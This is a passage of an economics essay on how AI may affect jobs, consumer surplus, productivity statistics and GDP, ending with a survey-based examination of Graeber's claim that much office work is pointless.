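Supporters of the Jevons argument can reply that the new jobs will come later. Esposito and Zhang (2026) make this case in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. They compare an established software business, which uses AI to answer support tickets, with an entrepreneur who uses it to build a new product. The business already has customers and tickets, so it can soon manage with fewer hours of work. The entrepreneur may have a prototype within days, but must still test it, find customers and win approvals before hiring anyone. Payroll statistics therefore record job losses before the new jobs.

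Some historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million on balance. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of private payroll jobs. These figures are weaker evidence of computers' effect on jobs than they seem, because a firm in its first year has no jobs to lose, so new firms always add jobs. In any economy, firms founded within the past twenty years will also employ a large share of workers.

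Esposito and Zhang tested the theory more directly by comparing industries, using patents from the 1980s to measure how exposed each one was to automation. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost an additional 5 per cent of its 1978 employment at older firms and gained less than 1 per cent at newer ones. By 1998, the estimated loss was about 9 per cent and the estimated gain about 6 per cent. The losses came before the gains, as the theory predicts, but the estimate for newer firms is so imprecise that the true gain could easily be zero.

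Esposito and Zhang also modelled an economy in which firms take time to expand. A sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a per cent, and the dip closes after about seven years. The size of the temporary loss therefore depends more on how fast firms adopt AI than on how good AI eventually gets. In their model, hours can still end up lower in the long run, because richer people may choose to work less.

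Up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs its firms created or destroyed. Their model predicts this when adoption is slow, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Applications and registrations for new businesses have risen by 10 to 20 per cent in industries where AI helps founders most, which is early evidence in their favour. Many of those businesses will never employ anyone, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. If that continues, the new firms could produce much more work and still hire far fewer people, especially new graduates, than start-ups did in the 1980s.

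## How much the extra output is worth, and what statistics count

If cheaper office work brings more output but few new jobs, its buyers are the most likely to gain. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price. A tenant who would have paid up to $120 to have a lease checked, but pays $50, has a surplus of $70.

### What buyers gain when the price falls

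Suppose a firm checks 100 leases a week for $100 each. AI then doubles its staff's productivity, and the firm halves the price to $50. Existing customers save $50 per check, or $5,000 a week. New customers gain less than $50 per check, because they would already have been buying checks if they valued them at $100. Someone who values a check at $95 gains $45, and someone who values it at $51 gains $1.

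If ε, the price elasticity of demand, stays constant, the total gain is

gain = S × (1 − r^(1 − ε)) / (1 − ε)

where S is what customers spent before ($10,000) and r is the new price divided by the old one (0.5). When ε is exactly 1, the gain is S × ln(1/r).

| ε | Checks per week at $50 | Gain to existing customers | Gain to new customers | Total gain | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
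| 0.5 | 141 | $5,000 | $860 | $5,860 | −29 per cent |
| 1 | 200 | $5,000 | $1,930 | $6,930 | none |
| 1.5 | 283 | $5,000 | $3,280 | $8,280 | +41 per cent |

Buyers therefore gain even when jobs disappear. If ε is 0.5 and labour is the firm's only cost, its staff earn $2,930 a week less in total, but customers gain twice that. Society would be $2,930 a week better off even if the people who lost their jobs never worked again, and nearly $5,860 better off if they quickly found equally good jobs. These figures leave out the distress of losing a job, and customers rarely compensate the people who lose their jobs.

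The extra output is worth less per unit than the original output. When ε is 1.5, the 183 additional checks are worth an average of $68 each to buyers, and each costs $50 to produce. Simple forecasts value them all at the old price of $100, which overstates their worth by nearly half.

Buyers can keep gaining after employment has peaked. In the earlier example of a town whose clients sign 480 contracts a week, halving the $300 review fee three times first raised and then cut the number of reviewers. The clients' surplus rose each time, from $6,000 a week to $37,500, then $63,400, then $78,800. Each halving added less than the one before, and even free reviews would bring the surplus only to $96,000.

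### What consumer surplus leaves out

What people would pay depends on how much money they have. A tenant facing eviction may be able to spare only $40 for legal help that could save their home, while a wealthy investor would pay $500 to have the lease on a holiday flat checked. At a price of $50, the investor has a surplus of $450 and the tenant buys nothing. Some economists correct for this by assuming that the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, $50 saved by someone who earns $20,000 a year counts as much as $500 saved by someone who earns $200,000, and cheap legal help for poor people could be worth many times its measured surplus. How much weight to give poorer people is an ethical judgement that price data can't settle.

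Consumer surplus also leaves out people who aren't party to the sale. Research is probably the largest case, since anyone can use a published result without paying for it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, models this benefit and finds that it grows slowly. If AI makes the economy 5 per cent larger, research budgets grow by about 5 per cent, which might raise the growth of ideas from 1.00 to 1.05 per cent a year. Even in the paper's most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, although a boost of that size would eventually make it about 10 per cent larger.

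Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound, partly because they assume that physical tasks such as laboratory work hold research back. Mathematics involves hardly any physical tasks, and AI is advancing much faster there. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US central bank staff, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

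### When owners keep the gain

Buyers get the whole gain only if competition forces the firm to pass on its savings. The table shows what happens to the lease firm at three prices when ε is 1.5 and each check now costs it $50.

| New price | Customers' gain | Owners' gain | Total gain | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | −50 per cent |
| $75 | $3,090 | $3,850 | $6,940 | −23 per cent |
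| $50 | $8,280 | $0 | $8,280 | +41 per cent |

The total gain shrinks as the price rises, because some people who value a check at more than the $50 it costs to produce go without one. A firm with few competitors can therefore leave society poorer than it could be while taking more of the gain. Its owners are part of society too, but share ownership is concentrated among wealthy people, so profits usually do less for poorer households than lower prices would.

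### Adding up tasks with Hulten's theorem

Economists go from savings on tasks to gains for the whole economy with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of all inputs, including machines and software as well as labour. For small improvements, TFP rises by the cost saving on each task multiplied by that task's share of all spending. Korinek and colleagues write this for AI as

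rise in TFP ≈ s × m × d × a

where s is labour's share of income, m is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, d is the share of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI, and a is the fall in the cost of each, in logarithms. An a of 0.45 means that the cost falls to e^(−0.45), or 64 per cent, of what it was.

If contract review made up a thousandth of all labour costs, AI did half of the reviews and *a* was 0.45, TFP would rise by 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.014 per cent. The effect is large only if AI cuts the cost of many tasks at once. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 per cent of tasks and does 40 per cent of the work on them, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 per cent. Their exact solution gives 2.9 per cent.

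Hulten's theorem leaves out how much demand responds to price, which matters little for small savings. If the price of a lease check fell by only $1, there would be few new customers, and each would gain at most $1. For large savings the formula can be inaccurate. It values halving the price at $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,930, whatever ε is. That is too high when ε is 0.5, where the true gain is $5,860, and too low when ε is 1.5.

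### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Most published forecasts use this formula, so they differ mainly in their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs used by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), and Korinek and colleagues.

| Forecast | Share of tasks AI affects | Share of those tasks done with AI | Fall in cost | Labour share | Rise in TFP |
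|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20 per cent | 23 per cent | 27 per cent | 53.5 per cent | 0.66 per cent in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 57 per cent | 6.8 per cent in 10 years |
| Korinek, modest | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.30 in logs | 60 per cent | 0.7 per cent by 2030 |
| Korinek, substantial | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.45 in logs | 60 per cent | 3.1 per cent by 2030 |
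| Korinek, extreme | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.80 in logs | 60 per cent | 13.4 per cent by 2030 |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs differs by more than threefold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes Acemoglu's low estimate to his assumptions that firms can profitably automate only a few tasks and that the savings measured in trials came mostly from easy tasks.

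AI use seems to have passed the level that Acemoglu forecast. He expected AI to take on 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent, of all tasks within ten years, but in mid-2026 it already assisted 6.3 per cent of American work hours and saved 2.2 per cent of all hours. With his labour share, that saving would raise TFP by about 1.2 per cent, nearly twice his forecast for the decade, if workers turned all of the saved time into output. The Danish and Korean surveys suggest that workers don't turn all of it into output.

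Some forecasts are higher than the formula justifies. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies a 19.9 per cent share of tasks by a 175 per cent rise in productivity and a 57 per cent labour share, which gives about 20 per cent over ten years. But the formula uses the fall in the cost of a task, which is 64 per cent when a worker becomes 175 per cent more productive. Using 64 per cent gives 7 per cent, and using logarithms gives about 11. The calculation also leaves out how many of the tasks people actually do with AI.

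Forecasts have varied widely from the beginning. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 2023 forecasts of 1.5 percentage points of additional growth a year by Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that Anthropic cut its estimate of the gain in annual labour productivity growth from 1.8 points in November 2025 to between 1.0 and 1.2 early in 2026. They put most private-sector estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 points, and note that Anthropic has an interest in high estimates.

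*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger and colleagues, surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical medium-run forecasts and 1.7 per cent in long-run ones. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the experts forecast annual growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050 if AI progresses extremely rapidly by 2030.

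Economists gave that rapid scenario only a 14 per cent chance, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so they might give it a higher chance now. But that might not change their growth forecasts much, because disagreement about what a given level of AI capability would do to the economy explains about 50 times as much of the variation in forecasts for 2030 as disagreement about how capable AI will be.

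### Why slow sectors limit growth

People who expect AI to have modest effects often point to the tasks it doesn't speed up. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them and a larger share on the rest, such as the string quartet performance in Baumol's example. Further improvements to the cheap tasks then matter less and less.

Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so when one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, the economy uses only about 0.5 per cent more of it relative to them. If a share ω of spending goes on tasks whose cost falls k-fold, output from the same inputs rises by a factor of

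1 / (1 − ω + ω/√k)²

The table applies this to tasks that make up 10 per cent of spending.

| Fall in cost | Rise in output by Hulten's formula | Rise in output with this elasticity | Share of spending still on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 per cent | 6 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| 10-fold | 26 per cent | 15 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 100-fold | 58 per cent | 21 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
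| Free | no limit | 23 per cent | 0 per cent |

Making these tasks free would therefore add less than a quarter to output, and a 10-fold fall in their cost would achieve most of that gain. Growth depends much more on how many tasks AI can do than on how cheaply it does them. If AI could do for free the tasks that make up half of all spending, output would rise fourfold.

The limit is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Some estimates of the elasticity are below 1 and others are above it. If it is above 1, buyers can switch away from slow tasks, so the gains have no such ceiling. AI may also learn to do the slow tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

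### Why early gains can be hidden

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this Solow's paradox. Computers did not show up in the productivity figures until the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Fortune (2026).

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain such delays with the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit a year, and 10 of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI. The firm produces 90 units with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The redesign is an investment, like a new building, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If it makes all 100 people 15 per cent more productive the next year, the firm produces 115 units, and its measured productivity rises by 28 per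 cent, nearly twice the true gain. The statistics understate growth while firms invest and overstate it when the investment raises output, so a chart of productivity dips before it climbs, like a J.

Jason Furman, the former White House adviser, thinks some firms are in the falling part of the J-curve. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he describes firms that have hired people to work out how to use AI but have nothing to sell from that work yet. Most firms hardly use AI, and perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and become much more productive.

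The J-curve is a good reason not to write off AI because of weak productivity figures. But people can also use it to excuse a technology that never raises productivity, since the early data look the same whether the gains come later or not at all.

### American productivity in late 2026

In the latest figures, output per hour in American businesses other than farms rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2 per cent over the three months. This was the fastest growth since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output grew while hours stayed the same. Productivity was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, up from the first estimate of 2.1 per cent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

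Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the recent pace is ordinary and looks fast mainly because growth in the 2010s was so slow.

So far, economists attribute little of the acceleration to AI. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the acceleration mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have tended to grow faster, but this explains little of the change in the total. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026) that businesses have invested heavily in equipment and research, and that many workers found better jobs after the pandemic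 and have since learned to do them well.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a different cause. In 2020 and 2021 firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. They have since hired slowly while output grew at its usual pace, which raised output per hour without any new technology. Hours growth slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted the slowdown, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude.

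Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024, when AI assisted only about 4 per cent of American work hours. They can rule out a large effect by then, but not one in 2026. There is some evidence of an effect in the information sector, which includes software. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics made a similar argument in *Fortune* (2026), noting that output in information and communication technology had risen as employment fell. But software firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, so Luck's explanation may apply to them too.

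Estimates of how much AI has added to productivity are still rough. Fortune reports that earlier research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed a 1.1 per cent rise in productivity between 2022 and late 2024 to generative AI. Overall productivity rose by about 4 per cent in 2023 and 2024, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the rise if people turned the time they saved into output. Yicai reports Furman's guess that AI has contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

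Total factor productivity (TFP) gives a less favourable picture than output per hour. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, and firms have bought a great deal of it for AI. TFP allows for the cost of that equipment. In the year to early 2026, it grew by only 0.07 per cent after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), which uses data up to the end of 2025, estimates the chance that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth at 57 per cent using output per hour and 21 per cent using TFP.

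The San Francisco Fed sees a hopeful parallel with the 1990s, when output per hour also sped up before TFP did and the boom became obvious only later. Luck thinks the parallel fails, because output grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3, and hours are now growing far more slowly than in the years before that boom. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.6 per cent and hours by 0.2 per cent, which fits Luck's account better. But hours might be growing slowly because the labour force has shrunk, in which case the figures would show little about AI or surplus staff.

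The answer matters for public finances. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office began including gains from AI in its forecasts. Luck estimates that if the recent acceleration proves temporary, the federal government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

### Who receives the gain

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, American workers' hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.4 per cent. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since BLS records began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7 per cent. If AI has added as little to productivity as most economists think, it can't explain much of this, but the figures show that productivity can rise without workers getting much of the benefit.

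Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that productivity gains should allow businesses to raise pay in the long run, and that workers would also gain if inflation cooled. In Korinek and colleagues' model, one reason for the delay is that AI needs data centres and other equipment, whose owners can charge more while it is scarce. In the middle scenario, wages in 2030 would be about 5.5 per cent higher than without AI if firms could build equipment quickly enough to keep its return unchanged. With a more realistic supply of equipment, they would be about 2 per cent higher.

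| By 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 per cent | +8.3 per cent | +32.4 per cent |
| Total income from labour | +0.6 per cent | +1.4 per cent | +0.5 per cent |
| Total income from capital | +3.1 per cent | +18.9 per cent | +81.4 per cent |
| Wages in office and other cognitive jobs | +0.4 per cent | −0.3 per cent | −11.5 per cent |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1 per cent | +5.9 per cent | +33.6 per cent |

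In the extreme scenario the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Within the group, income shifts from office workers to people such as electricians, whose work AI doesn't do in this model. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

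The model probably understates how unequal the result could be. It assumes that firms compete, so it leaves out any profits that a few dominant AI companies might make, and it gives everyone in the same type of job the same wage. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050 if AI progressed extremely rapidly, which would be the highest share since 1939. Taxes and transfers could reduce this inequality, and with GDP a third higher, a government could in principle use them to leave everyone better off, though none of these calculations shows that it would.

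### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use, so it misses much of what AI could do for people. Someone who drafts a will with a free AI chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 reduces GDP by $300, but may be just as well off with the draft, having kept the money. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's value to people at home because most of it lies outside GDP.

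GDP also leaves out leisure. If the contract firm used its whole gain to shorten hours, GDP would stay the same, though measured productivity would rise. If the staff instead spent the saved time relaxing at their desks, as many Koreans seem to, neither figure would change.

BLS's main productivity figures cover only businesses, not government or charities. The 4.9 per cent therefore doesn't include the gains at the legal aid clinic that represents five tenants for what one used to cost, or at the court that handles debt cases faster.

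Lower prices can make an industry look smaller. When ε is 0.5, customers' spending on lease checks falls from $10,000 a week to $7,070. Statisticians adjust for lower prices by dividing spending by a price index, and would find that output had risen by 41 per cent. But if they measured the price by the firm's hourly rate, which hasn't changed, they would report that output had fallen by 29 per cent. Services are harder to price than goods, so statisticians will probably miss some of the gain from cheaper office work.

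### What GDP includes regardless of its value

GDP includes spending on data centres as soon as companies build them, whether or not anyone uses them well. This is one reason AI has so far raised demand more clearly than the economy's capacity to produce. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because about three quarters of the additional spending goes on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 per cent. If the boom ended and those share gains were lost, most of this increase in GDP would disappear.

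More equipment also makes GDP grow faster than living standards. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, GDP is 8.3 per cent higher by 2030 but total factor productivity is only 3.1 per cent higher, largely because the economy has 13.8 per cent more capital. People have to consume less now or borrow to pay for that capital, so GDP overstates how much better off they are.

GDP also includes fees for work that cancels itself out, as when two heirs each hire a lawyer to fight over the same estate. It doesn't count such work separately when one company buys it from another, because GDP includes only final products. A contract review that a manufacturer buys is one of the costs of its goods. If the review is useless, it adds nothing to the goods, and either the manufacturer earns lower profits or its customers pay higher prices.

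Government offices don't have that check. National accounts value most public services at what they cost to provide, so a report that nobody reads adds as much to GDP as a useful one with the same budget. By the same rule, if AI let an office process twice as many benefit claims on the same budget, GDP would not change.

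## The charge that much office work is useless

Estimates of AI's benefits usually assume that office work is worth roughly what someone pays for it. Some critics deny this, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A large share of office work is pointless.
2. AI is best at exactly that work.
3. Therefore, finishing office work faster yields little real value.

### Graeber's theory

The anthropologist David Graeber made the best-known case that much work is pointless. In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013), he argued that technology had made the 15-hour week Keynes predicted possible, but that people had created pointless jobs instead of taking the time off. His 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*, defines such a job as paid work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee cannot justify its existence but feels obliged to pretend otherwise. The definition excludes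 useful but badly paid work, such as cleaning.

Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* lists the five categories in Graeber's book. Flunkies, such as some administrative assistants, make someone else feel important. Goons, such as lobbyists and telemarketers, deceive people on an employer's behalf. Duct tapers patch up problems that someone should have fixed properly, box tickers produce documents that nobody uses, and taskmasters give other people unnecessary work. One of Graeber's correspondents charged a drug company about £12,000 for a two-page report for a meeting that ran out of time before reaching it.

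*Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) summarises Graeber's explanation, which he calls managerial feudalism. He argues that since the 1970s the rich have increasingly made money by taking a share of existing wealth instead of producing things. They therefore spend less on production and more on entourages that protect their power and prestige, as feudal lords did, and the members of these entourages acquire assistants of their own.

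Graeber thought that more than half of all work might be pointless. He started from a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. He then supposed that 37 per cent of the other jobs exist to support the pointless ones, which would bring the total to about 60 per cent (0.37 + 0.37 × 0.63). Soffia and colleagues object that Graeber treats workers as the best judges of whether their jobs are pointless, so the 37 per cent already includes anyone in a pointless support job. That seems only partly right, because someone who cleans an office that produces nothing can still feel useful because the floor is clean. But Graeber had no evidence that 37 per cent of the other jobs support pointless ones.

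### Five ways for work to be useless

People who call a piece of office work useless can mean at least five things. The work may go unused, or it may be too poorly done to serve its purpose. It may only move income from one party to another, or it may harm people outside the transaction. Or it may have a real benefit that the worker can't see, in which case it isn't useless. The table applies these meanings to five kinds of work.

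| Work | Nobody uses it | It is bad | It only shifts income | It harms others | The worker can't see the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | The regulator files it unread | The writer copied last year's | Rarely | Rarely | Managers behave better because they must report |
| Tax scheme | Rarely, since the client uses it | The tax office rejects it | Other taxpayers make up the loss | The government cuts a service | Rarely |
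| Advertisement | People skip it | It doesn't explain the product | It moves buyers between similar brands | It sells gambling to addicts | It reaches someone who needed the product |
| Internal slide deck | The meeting never gets to it | Its figures are wrong | It wins budget from another department | It wastes colleagues' time | Writing it helped someone to decide |
| Audit that finds nothing | Rarely, since lenders rely on it | It missed a fraud | Rarely | Rarely | Staff take more care because they expect it |

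Suppose an adviser charges $100,000 for a scheme that saves a company $1 million in tax. The company gains $900,000 and other taxpayers lose $1 million, so together they are $100,000 worse off. This loss is the cost of using the adviser's time for the scheme instead of something productive. Because the client is grateful, the adviser may never feel useless.

Auditors can have the opposite problem. Suppose an audit of a factory's safety records costs $20,000 a year, and managers who know it is coming take enough care to cut the yearly chance of a $2 million accident from 3 to 1 per cent. The audit then prevents $40,000 of expected damage a year, twice its cost. Yet the auditor might find nothing for twenty years and conclude that the work is pointless.

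If the audit is useful, using AI to do it faster is a gain. If nobody reads a compliance report, the only gain is the time saved. If an advertisement does harm, producing such advertisements more cheaply could do more harm. A manager who works out a decision by writing the slide deck could lose that benefit by letting an AI write it.

### What workers say about their own jobs

Graeber's claim that workers know when their job is pointless is easy to test with surveys, and most surveys give much lower figures than his. Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used a 2015 survey of more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries. Eight per cent disagreed that their job was useful to society, and another 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Soffia and colleagues analysed the European Working Conditions Survey, in which 4.8 per cent of 29,784 EU employees said in 2015 that they rarely or never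 felt they were doing useful work.

Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, found a higher share in the United States, where 19 per cent of 1,811 respondents felt their jobs were useless. Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, report newer figures for the UK.

| Survey | Workers | Question | Share who felt useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2015 | Britain | Does your job make a meaningful contribution to the world? | 37 per cent |
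| Walo, 2015 data | United States | How often do you feel that you do useful work and have a positive impact on your community and society? | 19 per cent |
| Dur and van Lent, 2015 data | 37 countries | Is your job useful to society? | 8 per cent |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023–24 data | UK | How often do you feel that you do useful work? | 5 per cent |
| Soffia and colleagues, 2015 data | EU | How often do you feel that you do useful work? | 4.8 per cent |

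Much of the variation probably comes from the wording, since a hairdresser may well feel useful to customers without claiming to contribute to the world. In 2015 the share of British workers who felt useless was 37 per cent in the YouGov poll and 10 per cent in the survey that Dur and van Lent used. In the European survey it was 5.6 per cent for the UK and Ireland together.

The surveys also don't show the rapid growth in pointless jobs that Graeber described. The EU share fell from over 7 per cent in 2005. Dur and van Lent's corrected shares, published in *Corrigendum* (2019) after they fixed an error in their code, were 12 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in 1997 and 2005, and 8 per cent in 2015. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, more than 80 per cent of EU workers considered their work useful.

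Office workers are not especially likely to feel their work is useless either. In Soffia and colleagues' data, 1.9 per cent of business and administration professionals and 2.8 per cent of general clerks felt this way, compared with 8.1 per cent of cleaners and 15.2 per cent of labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Among British workers under 30, non-graduates were twice as likely as graduates to feel their work was useless, although Graeber blamed student debt for pushing graduates into pointless jobs.

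### Bad management or a useless occupation

Soffia and colleagues think that people feel useless mainly because of how their employers treat them. They draw on Karl Marx's idea of alienation, in which work prevents people from using and developing their abilities. People were more likely to feel useful if their boss respected them (a correlation of 0.32), if they could apply their own ideas (0.32) and if they had enough time to do the job (0.29). The effect of management may be smaller than these moderate correlations suggest, because someone who is unhappy for other reasons may give both the boss and the job a low rating.

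To test whether occupation itself matters, Walo compared workers whose jobs were equally routine, gave them the same freedom and had equally good management, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. People in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel their jobs were useless, managers were 1.9 times as likely, and office assistants 1.6 times. According to Love, legal occupations were the only ones on Graeber's list without a clear effect.

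Both studies can be right, because they answer different questions. *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory* (Dolan, 2023) reports that, before any adjustment, the American workers most likely to feel useless were in transport and moving goods (31.7 per cent). Many of them have routine jobs with little freedom. People in finance tend to have better conditions, but they feel useless more often than those conditions would predict. However, Walo's sample averages fewer than 90 people per occupation, and his adjusted figures don't measure the share of office work that is pointless.

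### Whether workers can judge social value

Walo told Dolan that his article cannot prove that any kind of work is truly useless. Dur and van Lent say the same about their study. Graeber wrote that no objective measure of social value exists and concluded that we should take workers' word for it, but the lack of a better measure doesn't make workers' judgments accurate.

Workers can underestimate how useful their work is. In Soffia and colleagues' data, 9.7 per cent of refuse collectors and similar workers felt useless, although a city would notice within days if refuse collection stopped. Workers can also overestimate their usefulness, especially when their work benefits a client at someone else's expense. Only 1.3 per cent of the group that includes lawyers felt useless, but Dur and van Lent cite estimates that jobs in finance and law impose costs on the rest of the economy. Pride or a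 bad week may also distort the answers.

Surveys about jobs also give little information about tasks, and AI mostly takes over tasks. Suppose 5 per cent of office workers have entirely pointless jobs, and everyone else spends a fifth of the week on pointless tasks. Then 24 per cent of working hours are pointless (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), but only 5 per cent of people would call their job pointless. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of hours. Graeber used a survey in which American office workers spent 46 per cent of their time on email, administration, inessential interruptions and wasteful meetings. Soffia and colleagues reply that dealing with an email isn't the same as wasting time.

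The surveys count against Graeber's claim that around half of jobs are pointless, but they don't rule out a lot of pointless work within useful jobs.

### Whether employers would pay for worthless work

Many people doubt that a company would keep paying for useless work. The marketing writer Seth Godin argues in his blog post *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work* that whoever pays for a job decides whether it is valuable, and that over time no job is pointless. A job that seems pointless to the employee might give the boss status or keep a large organisation steady.

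Competition makes very high estimates implausible. If wages were 60 per cent of a firm's costs and 37 per cent of those wages paid for useless work, the firm could cut its costs by 22 per cent without losing any output. A rival that did so could charge much less, so waste on that scale could hardly last long in a competitive industry, though a smaller amount could.

However, paying for something shows only that it is worth the money to the person who decides. Godin counts status for the boss as value, but the shareholders who fund a manager's entourage may disagree. Goldberg's New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* describes Brad Wang, an engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that senior staff knew would never launch. As far as he could tell, this kind of work only helped his bosses get promoted.

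Firms can also have good reasons to pay for useless work. They have to file a compliance report if the law requires it, whatever they think of it. In a recession they may keep idle staff to avoid rehiring later. Dur and van Lent found some support for this, since a larger share of people felt useless when the economy was weak. The tax scheme was well worth its fee to the client, although it left society worse off.

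Dur and van Lent found that 3 per cent of public-sector workers felt their jobs were useless, compared with 11 per cent in business. If competition prevented pointless work, one would expect the reverse. The gap is partly because the public sector employs so many teachers, nurses and firefighters, whose benefit is easy to see. Government clerks were closer to the average.

### Whether AI is best at pointless tasks

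Some of the work AI does well looks like Graeber's examples. Goldberg notes that AI assistants can take over some of a secretary's work and that chatbots can do telemarketing. But she also mentions translation and legal document review, which people often need.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about individual computer-based tasks they knew well, and collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks. For each task, the workers said how far they agreed with five statements, such as that the task felt pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. They also said how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it.

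People were keener to delegate tasks they found more pointless. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, the wish to delegate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). People also thought such tasks needed less human involvement, by about 0.22 points. Both effects are clear but modest, since even the larger is less than half the distance from one answer to the next.

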